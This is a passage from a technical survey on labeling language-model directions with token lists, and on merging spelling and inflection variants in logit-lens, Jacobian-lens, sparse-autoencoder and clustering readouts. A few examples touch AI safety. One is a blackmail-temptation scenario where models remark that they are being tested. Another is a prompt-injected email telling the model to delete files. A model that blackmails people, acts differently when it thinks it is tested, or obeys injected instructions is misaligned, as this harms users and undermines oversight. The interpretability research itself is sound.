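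| Position | " evaluation" | " Evaluation" | " recipe" | " Recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a sentence | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Heading | 0.10% | 0.90% | 0.10% | 0.90% |

If each word's set contains both forms, the difference between the log totals is zero in the sentence and in the heading. If the control set contains only " recipe", the difference is 0.02 in the sentence and 2.30 in the heading. Prompts with headings would then seem to be about evaluation, which changes the order of the prompts and therefore the AUC.

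The small sets of Donnelly and colleagues avoid this problem, because "deployment" appears in the same three spellings as "evaluation". By a hand count, one of the long lists has twice as many words as the other. In the original two-word readout, one control is "bicycl", presumably because that vocabulary has no single token for "bicycle". A fragment is a poor match for a whole word, and a control with the matching vocabulary entries would be better.

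Controls should match the chosen word in frequency and part of speech as well as in number of forms. "Fictional" is an adjective, while the controls are concrete nouns, so a state that merely favors adjectives would raise the score. A word with a common second meaning also needs a separate check. Answer letters have identical forms, but " A" is also the English article, and some of its probability after "Answer:" may belong to a reply such as "A metallic element", while " B" has no comparable second use.

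### Adding related words

Leaving out synonyms can cause a larger undercount than leaving out spellings. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a dictionary feature whose top tokens include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed it in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model remarked in 10 of 50 runs that the scenario was a test, down from 28. The feature evidently relates to recognizing tests, but a count of every spelling of "evaluation" could miss it.

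A longer list catches such cases, but its total measures something different. The total for " evaluation", "evaluation" and " Evaluation" estimates how strongly a state promotes one word. Once "score", "trial", "experiment" and "boundary" are in the set, a high total could come from a prompt about football, a court case, chemistry or a map. The deployment list has the same weakness, since "user", "app" and "product" would rise in any conversation about software. Anthropic's researchers similarly warned that "fictional" may become active in their own readout when someone is simply discussing novels. They suggested that a language model could filter out these false positives.

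Under the sum rule, the most probable words also dominate a long list, whether or not they are the most relevant. One remedy is to add up the forms of each word first and then average over the K words in the list:

list score = (1/K) × Σₖ ln(sum of p(t) over the forms t of word k)

Each word then has the same weight no matter how many vocabulary entries it has. An irrelevant word still counts as much as a relevant one, so the choice of words matters even more than under a plain sum. Reporting each word's score alongside the average would show whether "exam" or "boundary" produced the result.

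## Grouping tokens by learned similarity, and labels written by a language model

Rules that compare strings wrongly merge some tokens and cannot connect "exam" with "test". An alternative is to group tokens by their vectors in a model, assuming that tokens used in similar ways have similar vectors. These groups usually include synonyms, translations and word fragments as well as variants, so using them changes a label more than removing duplicates does.

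### Clusters of tokens in LENS

*Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2025) merges variants so that they can match in text search. A text embedding represents a whole text as one vector, so that a search engine can find passages whose vectors resemble the query's. In a lexicon-based embedding, each dimension stands for one vocabulary token. Without merging, a query that gives weight to " what" and a passage that gives weight to "What" don't match on that word.

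Their method, LENS, groups the 32,000 unembedding rows of Mistral 7B into 8,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm. K-means picks 8,000 starting points, assigns each row to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its rows, and repeats. LENS replaces the unembedding matrix with these averages, or centroids, and then fine-tunes the model to produce embeddings. The input embeddings stay as they were. The weight of a cluster in a text depends on the position where it scores highest:

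weight(c) = max over positions i of ln(1 + max(0, hᵢ · centroid_c))

Because a centroid is an average of rows, its dot product with a state is the average of the tokens' logits:

h · (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n = (h · u₁ + … + h · uₙ)/n

Before fine-tuning, LENS pools variants by the mean rule, so weak variants lower a cluster's score. Fine-tuning can reduce this problem because the model learns to produce states that suit the centroids. A fixed direction cannot adapt, so for a readout that uses such clusters, the highest logit in each cluster is probably a better score than the mean.

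The published clusters contain several kinds of relation:

| Tokens in one cluster | Relation |
|---|---|
| "review", "Review", "reviews", "reviewed", "Reviews" | spelling and inflection variants |
| "shows", "shown", "showed", "showing" | inflection variants |
| "educ", "education", "Educ", "Education", "educational", "Edu" | variants, fragments and a derived word |
| "quickly", "rapid", "rapidly", "swift" | synonyms |
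| "weather", "rather" (two members of a cluster) | similar spelling only |

The clusters also separate some variants. For the query "fastest growing bonsai trees", LENS gives high weights to one cluster with "fast" and "Fast" and to another with "faster" and "fastest". "COUNT" is in a different cluster from "count" and "Count", and "tom" is in a different one from "Tom" and "Tommy". The last split is useful because "tom" can be the beginning of "tomato" while "Tom" is usually a name, and lowercasing would have merged the two.

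On MTEB, a collection of 56 test sets for embeddings, LENS with 8,000 clusters averaged 71.63, and BGE-en-ICL, an ordinary embedding model trained on the same data, averaged 71.24. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, so Lei and colleagues also varied the number of clusters in a smaller experiment, with a tenth of the training data and seven test sets. Clustering generally gave better results than 32,000 separate tokens, even with only 2,000 clusters, and the gains were clearest at 16,000 and 8,000. But on a benchmark of question-answering searches in other domains, 4,000 clusters scored lower than 8,000 (50.28 versus 52.75), perhaps because the larger clusters merge too many tokens.

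These gains are consistent with the finding by Schäfer and colleagues that training on merged text makes prediction worse, because LENS merges only the output side and the model still receives every form as input. LENS is also designed for search, which benefits from joining "rapid" with "quickly", whereas a label that joins them no longer shows which of the two words a direction promotes.

### Splitting unembedding rows into shared features

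K-means puts each token in exactly one cluster, although "bug" belongs with insects as well as with software faults. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, let a token belong to many groups to different degrees. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on the model's internal states. It describes the row of token v as

u_v = μ + Σᵢ z_{v,i} dᵢ + r_v

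Here μ is the average row, the dᵢ are learned feature directions that all tokens share, z_{v,i} is the amount of feature i in the row, and r_v is the part left unexplained. In the main setup, each row uses at most 256 features. For Qwen3.5-2B, the autoencoder has 65,536 features to choose from. Multiplying by the state h splits the token's logit in the same way:

h · u_v = h · μ + Σᵢ z_{v,i} (h · dᵢ) + h · r_v

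When one token's logit is subtracted from another's, the first term cancels.

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The feature contributions add up to 20.43, leaving −0.06 unexplained. The main contributions come from features for software defects. The top tokens of one include "defect", "flaw" and "fault", and those of another include "debug" and "debugger". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for insects raise the score of "bug" relative to "error".

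He and colleagues compare this with a plain list of the tokens whose rows best match the difference between the rows for "bug" and "insect". The first twelve entries are eight variants of "bug", such as " Bug", "BUG" and " bugs", plus "_bug", " buggy", " insects" and a Chinese word for insect. Words that reveal the software sense, such as "debug", "glitch" and "flaw", start just below, at about half the cosine of the first entry. Merging variants would make a list of twelve more informative by bringing in some of these words. It would help less with the difference between "bug" and "error", where all of the top 30 are variants, fragments or translations of those two words.

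The first entry also gives a rough idea of how similar the unembedding rows of two spellings are. The row for " Bug" has a cosine of 0.49 with the difference between the rows for " bug" and " insect". If all three rows had the same length and the " insect" row were orthogonal to the other two, the cosine between the " bug" and " Bug" rows would be 0.49 × √2, or about 0.69.

Variants of a word often share features. The top tokens of one feature are "Crash", "crash", "crashes", "crashed" and "crashing", followed by forms of "bug" and by "panic". Other features represent form. One promotes single capital letters with a leading space, and another does the same for lowercase letters. One of the researchers checked the labels of 99 features that appear in the paper's charts and found that 14 concerned form (capitalization, spacing, fragments or punctuation). A language model given only the top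 tokens put 19 features in this class. The method thus separates meaning from form much as the additive model of word parts and form parts does, but it does not need a list of word pairs chosen in advance.

It doesn't collect all the variants of a word into one feature, however. In another example, the prompt asks the model to summarize an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete files. "Delete" scores 4.0 logits higher than "summarize", and three of the features on its side have overlapping top tokens:

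| Top tokens of the feature | Contribution to the lead of "delete" |
|---|---|
| "deleting", "deletes", "deleted" | 2.94 |
| "_delete", "Delete", "delete" | 1.70 |
| "Delete", "delete", "deletion" | 1.61 |

Together they contribute 6.24, which features for summarizing and communicating partly offset. The score is again divided, this time among features, and the contributions can be added because they are all parts of one logit difference. In some of their charts, He and colleagues combine features whose top tokens overlap.

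An intervention confirms that the features extend beyond the tokens used to choose them. He et al. chose features using five profane tokens and subtracted them from the final state of Qwen3.5-2B. In all 23 test cases where the model had ranked a different profane token above the alternative, the subtraction reversed the ranking. Lowering the logits of the five original tokens reversed none of them. But a sparse dictionary may not be necessary. In two other Qwen models, subtracting the average of the five tokens' rows reduced the probability of profane tokens more than subtracting the features did.

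Features can also group a word with its translations. The researchers fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same states of Qwen3.5-9B. At layer 26, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to the top token's score for 75%. For example, one lens gave "London" and the other gave 伦敦, the city's Chinese name. A label based on the shared feature would identify the city correctly but leave out the language, which is what Wendler and colleagues wanted to measure.

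Across six models, the features reproduced 72% to 81% of the tested logit differences with the correct sign and an error of less than half the true value. The features also depend on the training run. When He and colleagues retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, they typically needed up to three new features to recover 83% to 90% of an old feature's top tokens. It is therefore weak evidence that the model treats two variants as one word if they share a feature in one dictionary.

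### Dictionary directions with a token as their name

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, build the names into the dictionary. They train a sparse autoencoder on a model's states in the usual way, but add a second goal: each direction should lie close to the input embedding of some token. The alignment of direction dᵢ is its highest cosine with any token's embedding e_v:

sᵢ = max over v of cos(dᵢ, e_v)

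The training loss is the reconstruction error minus a small constant times the average alignment. Each direction is named after its nearest token, which can change during training.

In the first 11 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, 89% to 94% of the directions reached an alignment of at least 0.8, and most of these were close to 1. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, typical alignments were 0.1 to 0.2 and none reached 0.8. Both kinds of dictionary explained 96.5% of the variance in the states, so the names did not make the reconstruction worse, but forcing every direction to equal a token embedding exactly ruined it.

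When a word has several variants, the maximum rewards closeness to just one of them. Suppose the embeddings of n variants all have cosine c with each other. A direction exactly in the middle then has the following cosine with each variant:

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With c = 0.4, the average that Schäfer and colleagues measured for real variants, the result is 0.84 for two variants and 0.71 for six. A direction that represented all six forms equally would fall below the 0.8 cutoff, and training would reward it for moving towards a single form. The many alignments near 1 indicate that most directions end up almost exactly at one token. The training goal may therefore partly determine which variant appears in the name. If a direction lay midway between "corner" and "corners", a tiny difference in cosine would determine which of the two became its name.

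The names shown for the sentence "The cafe is located on Baker Street, just around the corner from the avenue" include both "corner" and "corners", although the sentence contains only the singular. Someone who took the name "corners" literally would not expect that direction to be active here, so dropping the plural would make the name more faithful.

Several directions can also have the same name. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 119,016 aligned directions have only 77,371 different names. Merging variants would give even more directions the same name, and a reader could not tell from the name whether they were duplicates or responded to different uses of the word. Zhang and colleagues warn that a name is only a starting point for explaining a direction. They take names from input embeddings, which in Llama differ from the unembedding rows, so a direction can respond to the word it is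 named after without promoting that word.

### Labels written from a token list, and two tests of them

A language model can also read a whole top-token list and write a label. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) project a feature onto the vocabulary and give the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini, which describes what they have in common. The method has no separate step for merging variants, but the labels usually name a concept and so leave out spelling differences. For instance, one feature of Gemma 2 2B received a label about measuring time in days, weeks and months. Such a label would also omit a capital letter or plural form that the tokens shared, unless the labeller mentioned it.

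Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with labels based on the texts that most strongly activate the feature, and with labels based on the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random prompts. They used two tests that together give a practical measure of whether a label is faithful.

- The input test asks whether the label predicts what activates the feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence is scored by the highest activation on any of its tokens. The label passes if the first five sentences have the higher average.
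- The output test asks whether the label predicts what the feature makes the model write. The researchers generate 12 short texts while amplifying the feature, and do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini reads the label and must pick the matching set of texts. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Source of the label | Input test, neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B |
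|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| Projected tokens | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Tokens changed by amplifying | 74.0% | 54.9% |

In all the models and feature types tested, labels from tokens predicted outputs better than labels from activating texts did, but predicted inputs less well. Combining the sources usually improved the results. For Gemma 2 2B, the combined labels did 6% to 10% better than the best single source on both tests. A top-token list is therefore only part of the evidence for a label, even when its variants are merged well.

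Two quite different labels for the same feature can both pass the tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the labels of 100 features passed both tests, then compared by hand each feature's label from activating texts with its label from projected tokens. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, and the token-based label was broader for 23%. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

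Both tests are especially likely to miss differences of form. Suppose a feature is active only on "Food" with a capital, and the label is "food". If one of the five sentences about food begins with "Food" and produces an activation of 10, the average is 2. The average for the neutral sentences is 0, so the label passes the input test. The more accurate label "the capitalized word Food" might produce an average of 10, but it also just gets a pass. The output test has a similar weakness, because the two random features will usually concern other topics, and a label with the right topic but the wrong form is enough to rule them out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that grading the input test as pass or fail may oversimplify how a feature behaves.

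Another of their experiments suggests an easy way to check which forms of a word activate a feature. Some features are "dead", meaning that no text in a large dataset activates them. The researchers wrote prompts based on the projected tokens and activated 576 such features. In 423 cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Similar prompts could be used to test " river", "River" and " rivers" separately.

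The more recent *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on steering vectors built for 334 concepts, so the meaning of each direction was known in advance. One method turns the ten highest tokens from the Jacobian lens into a short prose summary. With this summary, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right concept from ten candidates 85.3% of the time. The paper's own method, a language model trained to write texts that activate a given direction, reached 95.8%. For 119 steering vectors that represent behaviours, such as personality traits, the two methods scored 71.4% and 83.7%. Ten tokens are usually enough to identify a topic. If variants filled many of the ten places in the failed cases, merging them might close part of the gap.

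### Scores that require an exact token

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, skip the written label and treat a feature's top 20 tokens as its description. They define three scores:

- The input score is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that are in the list.
- The output score measures the effect of strongly amplifying the feature after the words "In my experience,". It is the probability of the highest-ranking token from the list, slightly reduced if its rank is low, minus the same quantity without amplification.
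- Generation success is the average number of tokens from the list that appear in each generated text.

As defined, all three require an exact match. If " rivers" activates a feature and the list contains only " river", the input score does not count it.

Two features of Gemma 2 show what merging can and cannot do for a label:

| Five highest tokens | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| "PRIMARY", " PRIMARY", " Primary", " primary", "Primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
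| " hair", " Hair", " hairs", "hair", "Hair" | 0 | 0.81 |

Merging the variants in each list gives the labels "primary" and "hair". The label "primary" predicts what activates its feature but not what the feature makes the model write. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified that feature, the model repeated "school", as though it were continuing a text that ended in "primary". The label "hair" does predict the output, since the model wrote about a girl's hair, but the tokens that activate the feature are not in its list. Merging makes both lists easier to read, but it does not show whether a label describes what activates the feature or what the feature makes the model write.

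Exact matching can also make a score too low. The output score uses the probability of only one token, so it follows the maximum rule. Suppose amplifying a feature gives " hair" a probability of 0.50, " Hair" 0.30 and "hair" 0.15. The output score would be about 0.50, although the word's total probability is 0.95. The feature would still pass a threshold of 0.01, which already removes about 60% of features. But it would fail the strictest threshold in the paper, 0.9, only because the word's probability is divided among spellings.

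Selecting features by output score still worked well. Average generation success rose from 0.5–0.6 without selection to 1.1–1.4 with the 0.9 threshold. Output score and generation success agree partly by construction, because both use the same 20 tokens. On AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, a threshold of 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

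A researcher who wants to count variants should match by word after the list is fixed. Merging variants first and then refilling the list to 20 different words would make all three scores easier to raise, because more words would count as a match, so the scores before and after merging would not be comparable.

### Comparing labels from raw and merged lists

None of the main experiments described here compares a label written from a raw list with one written from the same list after merging. The nearest is the variation of cluster numbers in LENS, which measured the quality of text embeddings. The two tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a direct comparison fairly easy to set up. The same language model would write labels from four versions of each feature's list:

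| Version | Contents |
|---|---|
| Raw | the 50 highest tokens |
| Merged | the different words among those 50 tokens, each listed once |
| Refilled | the 50 highest different words |
| Annotated | the refilled list, with the promoted forms of each word beside it |

The first two versions cover the same tokens, so any difference between them would come from removing the forms and the repetition. The repetition may be useful, because listing "river" six times gives a labeller a reason to treat it as the main word. Comparing the merged and refilled versions would show how much filling the freed places helps. Comparing the refilled and annotated versions would show whether a labeller uses the forms when they are provided.

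Gur-Arieh and colleagues found their token-based methods sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the instructions to the labeller should be as similar as the four formats allow, and each list needs several labels. The experiment would then run the input and output tests on each label. Neither test is strict about a word's form, so the experiment also needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the capitalization or inflection of one word. Using only the label, a judge would predict which sentence activates the feature more, or that both activate it equally. For the feature that requires a capital, the label "the capitalized word Food" gives the judge a reason to choose the sentence with "Food", which the label "food" does not.

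The 4,160 features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled from Gemma 2 2B would be enough to detect a small effect. Suppose 5.5% of features pass a test only with the merged list and 4.5% pass only with the raw list. Merging then raises the pass rate by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about √0.10 / √4,160, or 0.5 points. With 100 features, the standard error would be 3.2 points, too large to detect the gain.

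An average over all features could still hide opposite effects, so the results should be split between lists with one word in several forms and lists with many words in one form. When a list has one word in several forms, the refilled list should do at least as well as the raw one on the input and output tests. When it has many words in one form, merging might hardly affect those tests but should lead to more wrong predictions on the sentence pairs. If the wrong predictions did not increase, labellers would probably be ignoring the form even when the raw list shows it, and the annotated version would be the one to improve.

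## Reading whole words instead of tokens

Merging variants can't recover a word that the vocabulary contains only in pieces. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) that Llama 2 splits " Hawaii" into " Hawai" and "i", but " hawaii" into " ha", "w", "ai" and "i". If a state promoted both spellings, " Hawai" and " ha" would appear in the top-token list. No lemmatizer would connect those two tokens, and " ha" also begins many unrelated words.

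A readout that scores whole words could list "Hawaii" directly. Someone would still have to decide whether "Hawaii" and "hawaii" are one word or two, so scoring whole words may solve the problem of split words but not that of variants.

### Whether a model forms words internally

A readout of words makes most sense if the model itself combines the pieces of a word into one vector. To look for signs of this, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a state. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both for that token and for the ones before it. Other tokens did not show this drop. Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as the trace of an implicit vocabulary that maps groups of tokens to units of meaning such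 as "northeastern", "Neil Young" or "break a leg".

Feucht and colleagues then tried to list this vocabulary. They scored a sequence highly if the probes became worse at identifying its tokens between layers 1 and 9 but not at identifying the tokens before it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. According to the published version of their paper, 31% of these were multi-token words, but they covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 the figures were 4% and 0.1%, partly because its larger vocabulary splits fewer words, and the method found phrases such as "gold medalists" instead. The list is therefore far too incomplete to use as a dictionary for labeling. The probes also don't measure whether "Hawaii" and "hawaii" end in similar states, which merging them depends on.

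In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which input embedding was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. For words without a token of their own, they inserted the hidden state into a prompt to repeat a word and checked whether the model wrote the whole word.

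| Input | Word recovered at the best layer | Word recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split artificially | over 80% | 93% |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
| Word with no token of its own | 64% | 77% |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, from which its feed-forward layers retrieve words. In their test, "cats" counted as recovered only if the closest embedding was that of "cats" rather than "cat", so the recovered units are exact word forms, not lemmas. A readout based on such a lexicon would not depend on how the tokenizer splits a word, but it would still have separate entries for "cat" and "cats".

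More recently, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, questioned whether the model looks words up at all. They split words artificially and compared each one's state near the end of the model with the state of the same word as a single token. Llama 2 7B builds the word's representation mostly in its second layer. A few attention heads pass a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the layer's feed-forward part combines it with the last piece's own vector. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output from zero to its normal size, the cosine similarity of the two states rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. A lookup that either finds a word or misses it should have produced a jump. They found the same two stages in all 12 models they tested, although some models needed up to ten layers to complete them.

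If the model computes a word's vector from its pieces, how well this works can depend on the split. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicts nearly the same next tokens as after the single token "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". This second split follows the grammar but fails, so one can't assume that the model builds an inflected form from a base word and an ending. Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens, so it remains open whether words that are always split, such as " hawaii" in Llama 2, go through the same process.

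### Giving a split word its own row

Adding a row to the unembedding matrix for a word that is split into several tokens lets the whole word appear in a top-token list. Kaplan and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B. For each new word, they took the earliest state from which the model could repeat the word. They used linear maps fitted on existing tokens to convert that state into an input embedding and an unembedding row, then adjusted the new rows in a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged.

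The old pieces remain alongside the new row, so the model has two ways to begin the same word. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct when one of the new words came next.

| Text | Original model, first piece | New entry | New entry or first piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 17.1% | 28.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

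In English, many correct predictions still went to the word's first token. The method made the whole word visible, but it also created a new pair of competing entries that differ in segmentation instead of spelling. In Arabic, almost all correct predictions went to the new whole-word entries. A readout that includes these entries would have to pool each one with the word's first token, although that token may also begin other words.

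### Comparing a state with words in sentences

A readout can compare a state with other stored states instead of using the unembedding matrix. For *LATENTLENS* (2026), Krojer, Nayak and colleagues ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the state of every token at eight layers. To read a new state, the method computes its cosine similarity with all the stored states and returns the captions that produced the nearest ones. If the nearest state comes from a token that is only part of a word, the method can return the whole word.

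LatentLens was designed to interpret image patches in models that process both images and text. Averaged over 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68% of patches interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one of five descriptions fitted the image. These figures provide little evidence about variants of a word, because an image patch has no spelling. Part of the difference may also arise because GPT-5 received whole words from LatentLens but only tokens, which can be word fragments, from the logit lens.

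Applying LatentLens to text could make repeated words more of a problem. A vocabulary has at most a handful of entries for "clock", but LatentLens's store has one vector for every time the word occurs in the captions. The five nearest vectors could all come from captions with "clock" or "clocks". Keeping only the best match for each word would free the other places for different words, as it does in a token list. Adding up the similarities would favour frequent words even more than adding up token probabilities does, because the number of copies depends on how often the word occurs in the corpus.

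The sentences show where each word appears, which a token list does not. If the nearest states for a direction all belonged to capitalized words at the start of a sentence, a reader could see that the position might matter more than the words. Image captions work poorly for this because many are phrases, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", rather than full sentences. A corpus for studying variants would need headings, sentence openings, and singular and plural forms in similar numbers.

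### Extending the Jacobian lens to words and phrases

The Jacobian lens, with its one vector per token, has the same difficulty with split words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, the researchers asked Claude to write short passages that lead naturally to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the states at the final position to get μ_w. The word's vector at a given layer is

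t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what the states have in common regardless of which word follows. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot. If the states followed a bell curve in every direction, t_w would be proportional to the average effect of a small change in the state on the probability of saying w, which is close to what the Jacobian lens measures.

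In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the ordinary Jacobian lens gives "black" and "ext" among its top tokens, while the template lens gives "blackmail". The researchers also tested 126 questions that require an unspoken intermediate concept, such as "photosynthesis". The ordinary lens found far fewer of these concepts as word length increased from one token to four, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Its vectors also affect the model's output. When the researchers swapped the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the model said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German instead of Russian.

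With this method, the researcher merges variants by choosing the passages. Passages that lead to "river", "rivers" and "River" could all contribute to one averaged vector, or each form could have its own. The mix of passages determines what a shared vector represents. If nine tenths of them led to " river" in the middle of a sentence, a state just before "River" in a heading might score low. A separate vector for "rivers" may partly represent that a plural noun comes next, because passages that lead to "rivers" often end in words such as "many" or "two". Comparing it with the vectors for "lakes" and "taxes" would show how large that part is.

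The template lens has other drawbacks. In early layers it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, and some words rank highly in many texts where they are irrelevant. At the final layer, the word the model wrote next was among the top ten only 67% of the time. Each word also takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The same paper trains two more models to handle phrases, which can't all be listed in advance. One converts any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. The other, the "oracle", takes a state and outputs phrases whose vectors together come as close as possible to that state. In the blackmail scenario, its phrases include "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These overlap in meaning, much as " river" and "River" do, but no rule about spaces or capitals would merge them. On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance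 in the rescaled states, leaving most of it unexplained.

### Removing redundant spellings by decomposition

Exact repetition doesn't help the oracle, because a second phrase with the same vector would not bring the sum any closer to the state. The researchers use the same idea with the ordinary Jacobian lens when they want a list of separate concepts. They look for a small set of token vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes close to the state. They report that the resulting list is typically less redundant than a list of the highest-scoring tokens.

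Suppose, for example, that the vectors for " river" and "River" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.7. The simplest version of the procedure picks the highest-scoring vector, subtracts the state's component along it, and scores the remaining tokens on what is left.

| The state consists of | Score of " river" | Score of "River" | Score of "River" after subtracting " river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the " river" vector only | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
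| both vectors equally | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.51 |

In the first row, "River" scored highly only because its vector resembles that of " river", so it disappears from the list. In the second row, it keeps part of its score because the state contains something that " river" alone can't explain. Unlike lowercasing, this procedure doesn't need a rule for which strings belong to the same word, and it can keep a spelling that matters. It would also remove " lake" if it scored highly only because of its resemblance to " river". The procedure works for a fixed direction too, because doubling the direction doubles all the weights. However, it doesn't add up the variants' scores, and when two variants are almost equally close to the state, a tiny difference determines which one appears.

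### Lexical reference frames

A further proposal keeps tokens as its unit but takes the context into account. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, start from the observation that the effect of a state on a token depends on the text before it, because the remaining layers attend to that text. They define the direction for token v at a particular state as

bₗ(v) = ∂(z_v − average logit) / ∂hₗ

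This is the direction in which a small change to the state raises the token's logit fastest relative to the average logit. The Jacobian lens instead uses the same direction in every context. Gu and colleagues prove that if a token's directions in different contexts have an average cosine of κ with one another, no single direction can have an average cosine above √κ with them. Halfway through the two models they tested, √κ was 0.30 for SmolLM3 3B and 0.35 for OLMo3 7B, so the same token's directions in two contexts had an average cosine of about 0.1.

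LexFrame runs a state through the model's own remaining layers while leaving out part of the attention. LexFrame[0] replaces the output of every later attention step with the output a linear regression predicts from that step's input. LexFrame[1] lets the state attend to earlier positions but uses LexFrame[0] to update those positions. Each higher order adds a round of attention, and with enough rounds the readout is identical to the model's output. The table compares the readouts with the model's output, averaged over layers. A divergence of zero means that two distributions are the same.

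| Readout | Divergence, SmolLM3 3B | Divergence, OLMo3 7B | Same top token, SmolLM3 3B | Same top token, OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 | 5.66 | 4% | 15% |
| Jacobian lens | 7.51 | 6.19 | 14% | 13% |
| LexFrame[0] | 0.87 | 0.93 | 64% | 64% |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.16 | 0.15 | 86% | 86% |

Running a state through most of the model should bring the readout close to the model's output, while the Jacobian lens is also meant to find concepts that the model is not about to write. The table therefore shows that LexFrame predicts the next token from an intermediate state much better, but not that it gives better labels for what the state represents.

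The frames don't merge variants. In one example, OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". Of the layers listed, "Guardian" first ranks top at layer 16 with LexFrame[1], layer 20 with the Jacobian lens and layer 24 with the logit lens. A lowercase "guardian" would have its own direction and score. But because LexFrame uses the context, it should mostly promote the spelling that fits, as the model's final predictions do.

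LexFrame also offers a way to separate variants. The direction that raises a token fastest tends to raise similar tokens too, which for " river" would presumably include "River". Gu and colleagues therefore compute a second direction, the smallest change to the state that comes closest to raising only one token. Moving a state along this second direction raised the intended token more than any other in 84% of cases for SmolLM3 and 97% for OLMo3, compared with 54% and 73% for the first direction.[1] A researcher could use the second direction to strengthen one spelling and check whether the model's later text changes in anything besides capitalization.

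A fixed direction, such as a steering vector, has no context and therefore no single frame. Gu and colleagues note that their limit also applies to feature labels made by projecting features onto the vocabulary. The same vector might promote " river" in the middle of a sentence and "River" at the start of a line, and a list based on averages would show both. Merging the two entries would hide the fact that the promoted form depends on the context, which computing the dot product of the vector with bₗ(v) in each context would reveal.

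### Words as sequences of token vectors

The linear models of word meaning described earlier compare single unembedding rows, which excludes most words. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, extend them by representing a word as the ordered sequence of its tokens' rows:

W = (u(t₁), u(t₂), …, u(tₙ))

In mathematics, a sequence of vectors is a frame if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Valois and colleagues found that the token vectors of over 99% of the words in a large multilingual dictionary form a frame. The order of the vectors matters because different words can contain the same tokens. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad", so averaging the two token vectors would give the same result for both words.

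They represent a concept by the average frame of words that share a meaning, including translations. Their dictionary lists only lemmas, so "runs", "ran" and "running" all come under "run". This removes inflected forms before any model is involved, but the frames then can't show whether a direction aligns more with past-tense forms. Spelling variants remain a problem. In Llama 2, the frame for " Hawaii" would have two vectors and the frame for " hawaii" would have four, and they would share only the vector for the final "i".

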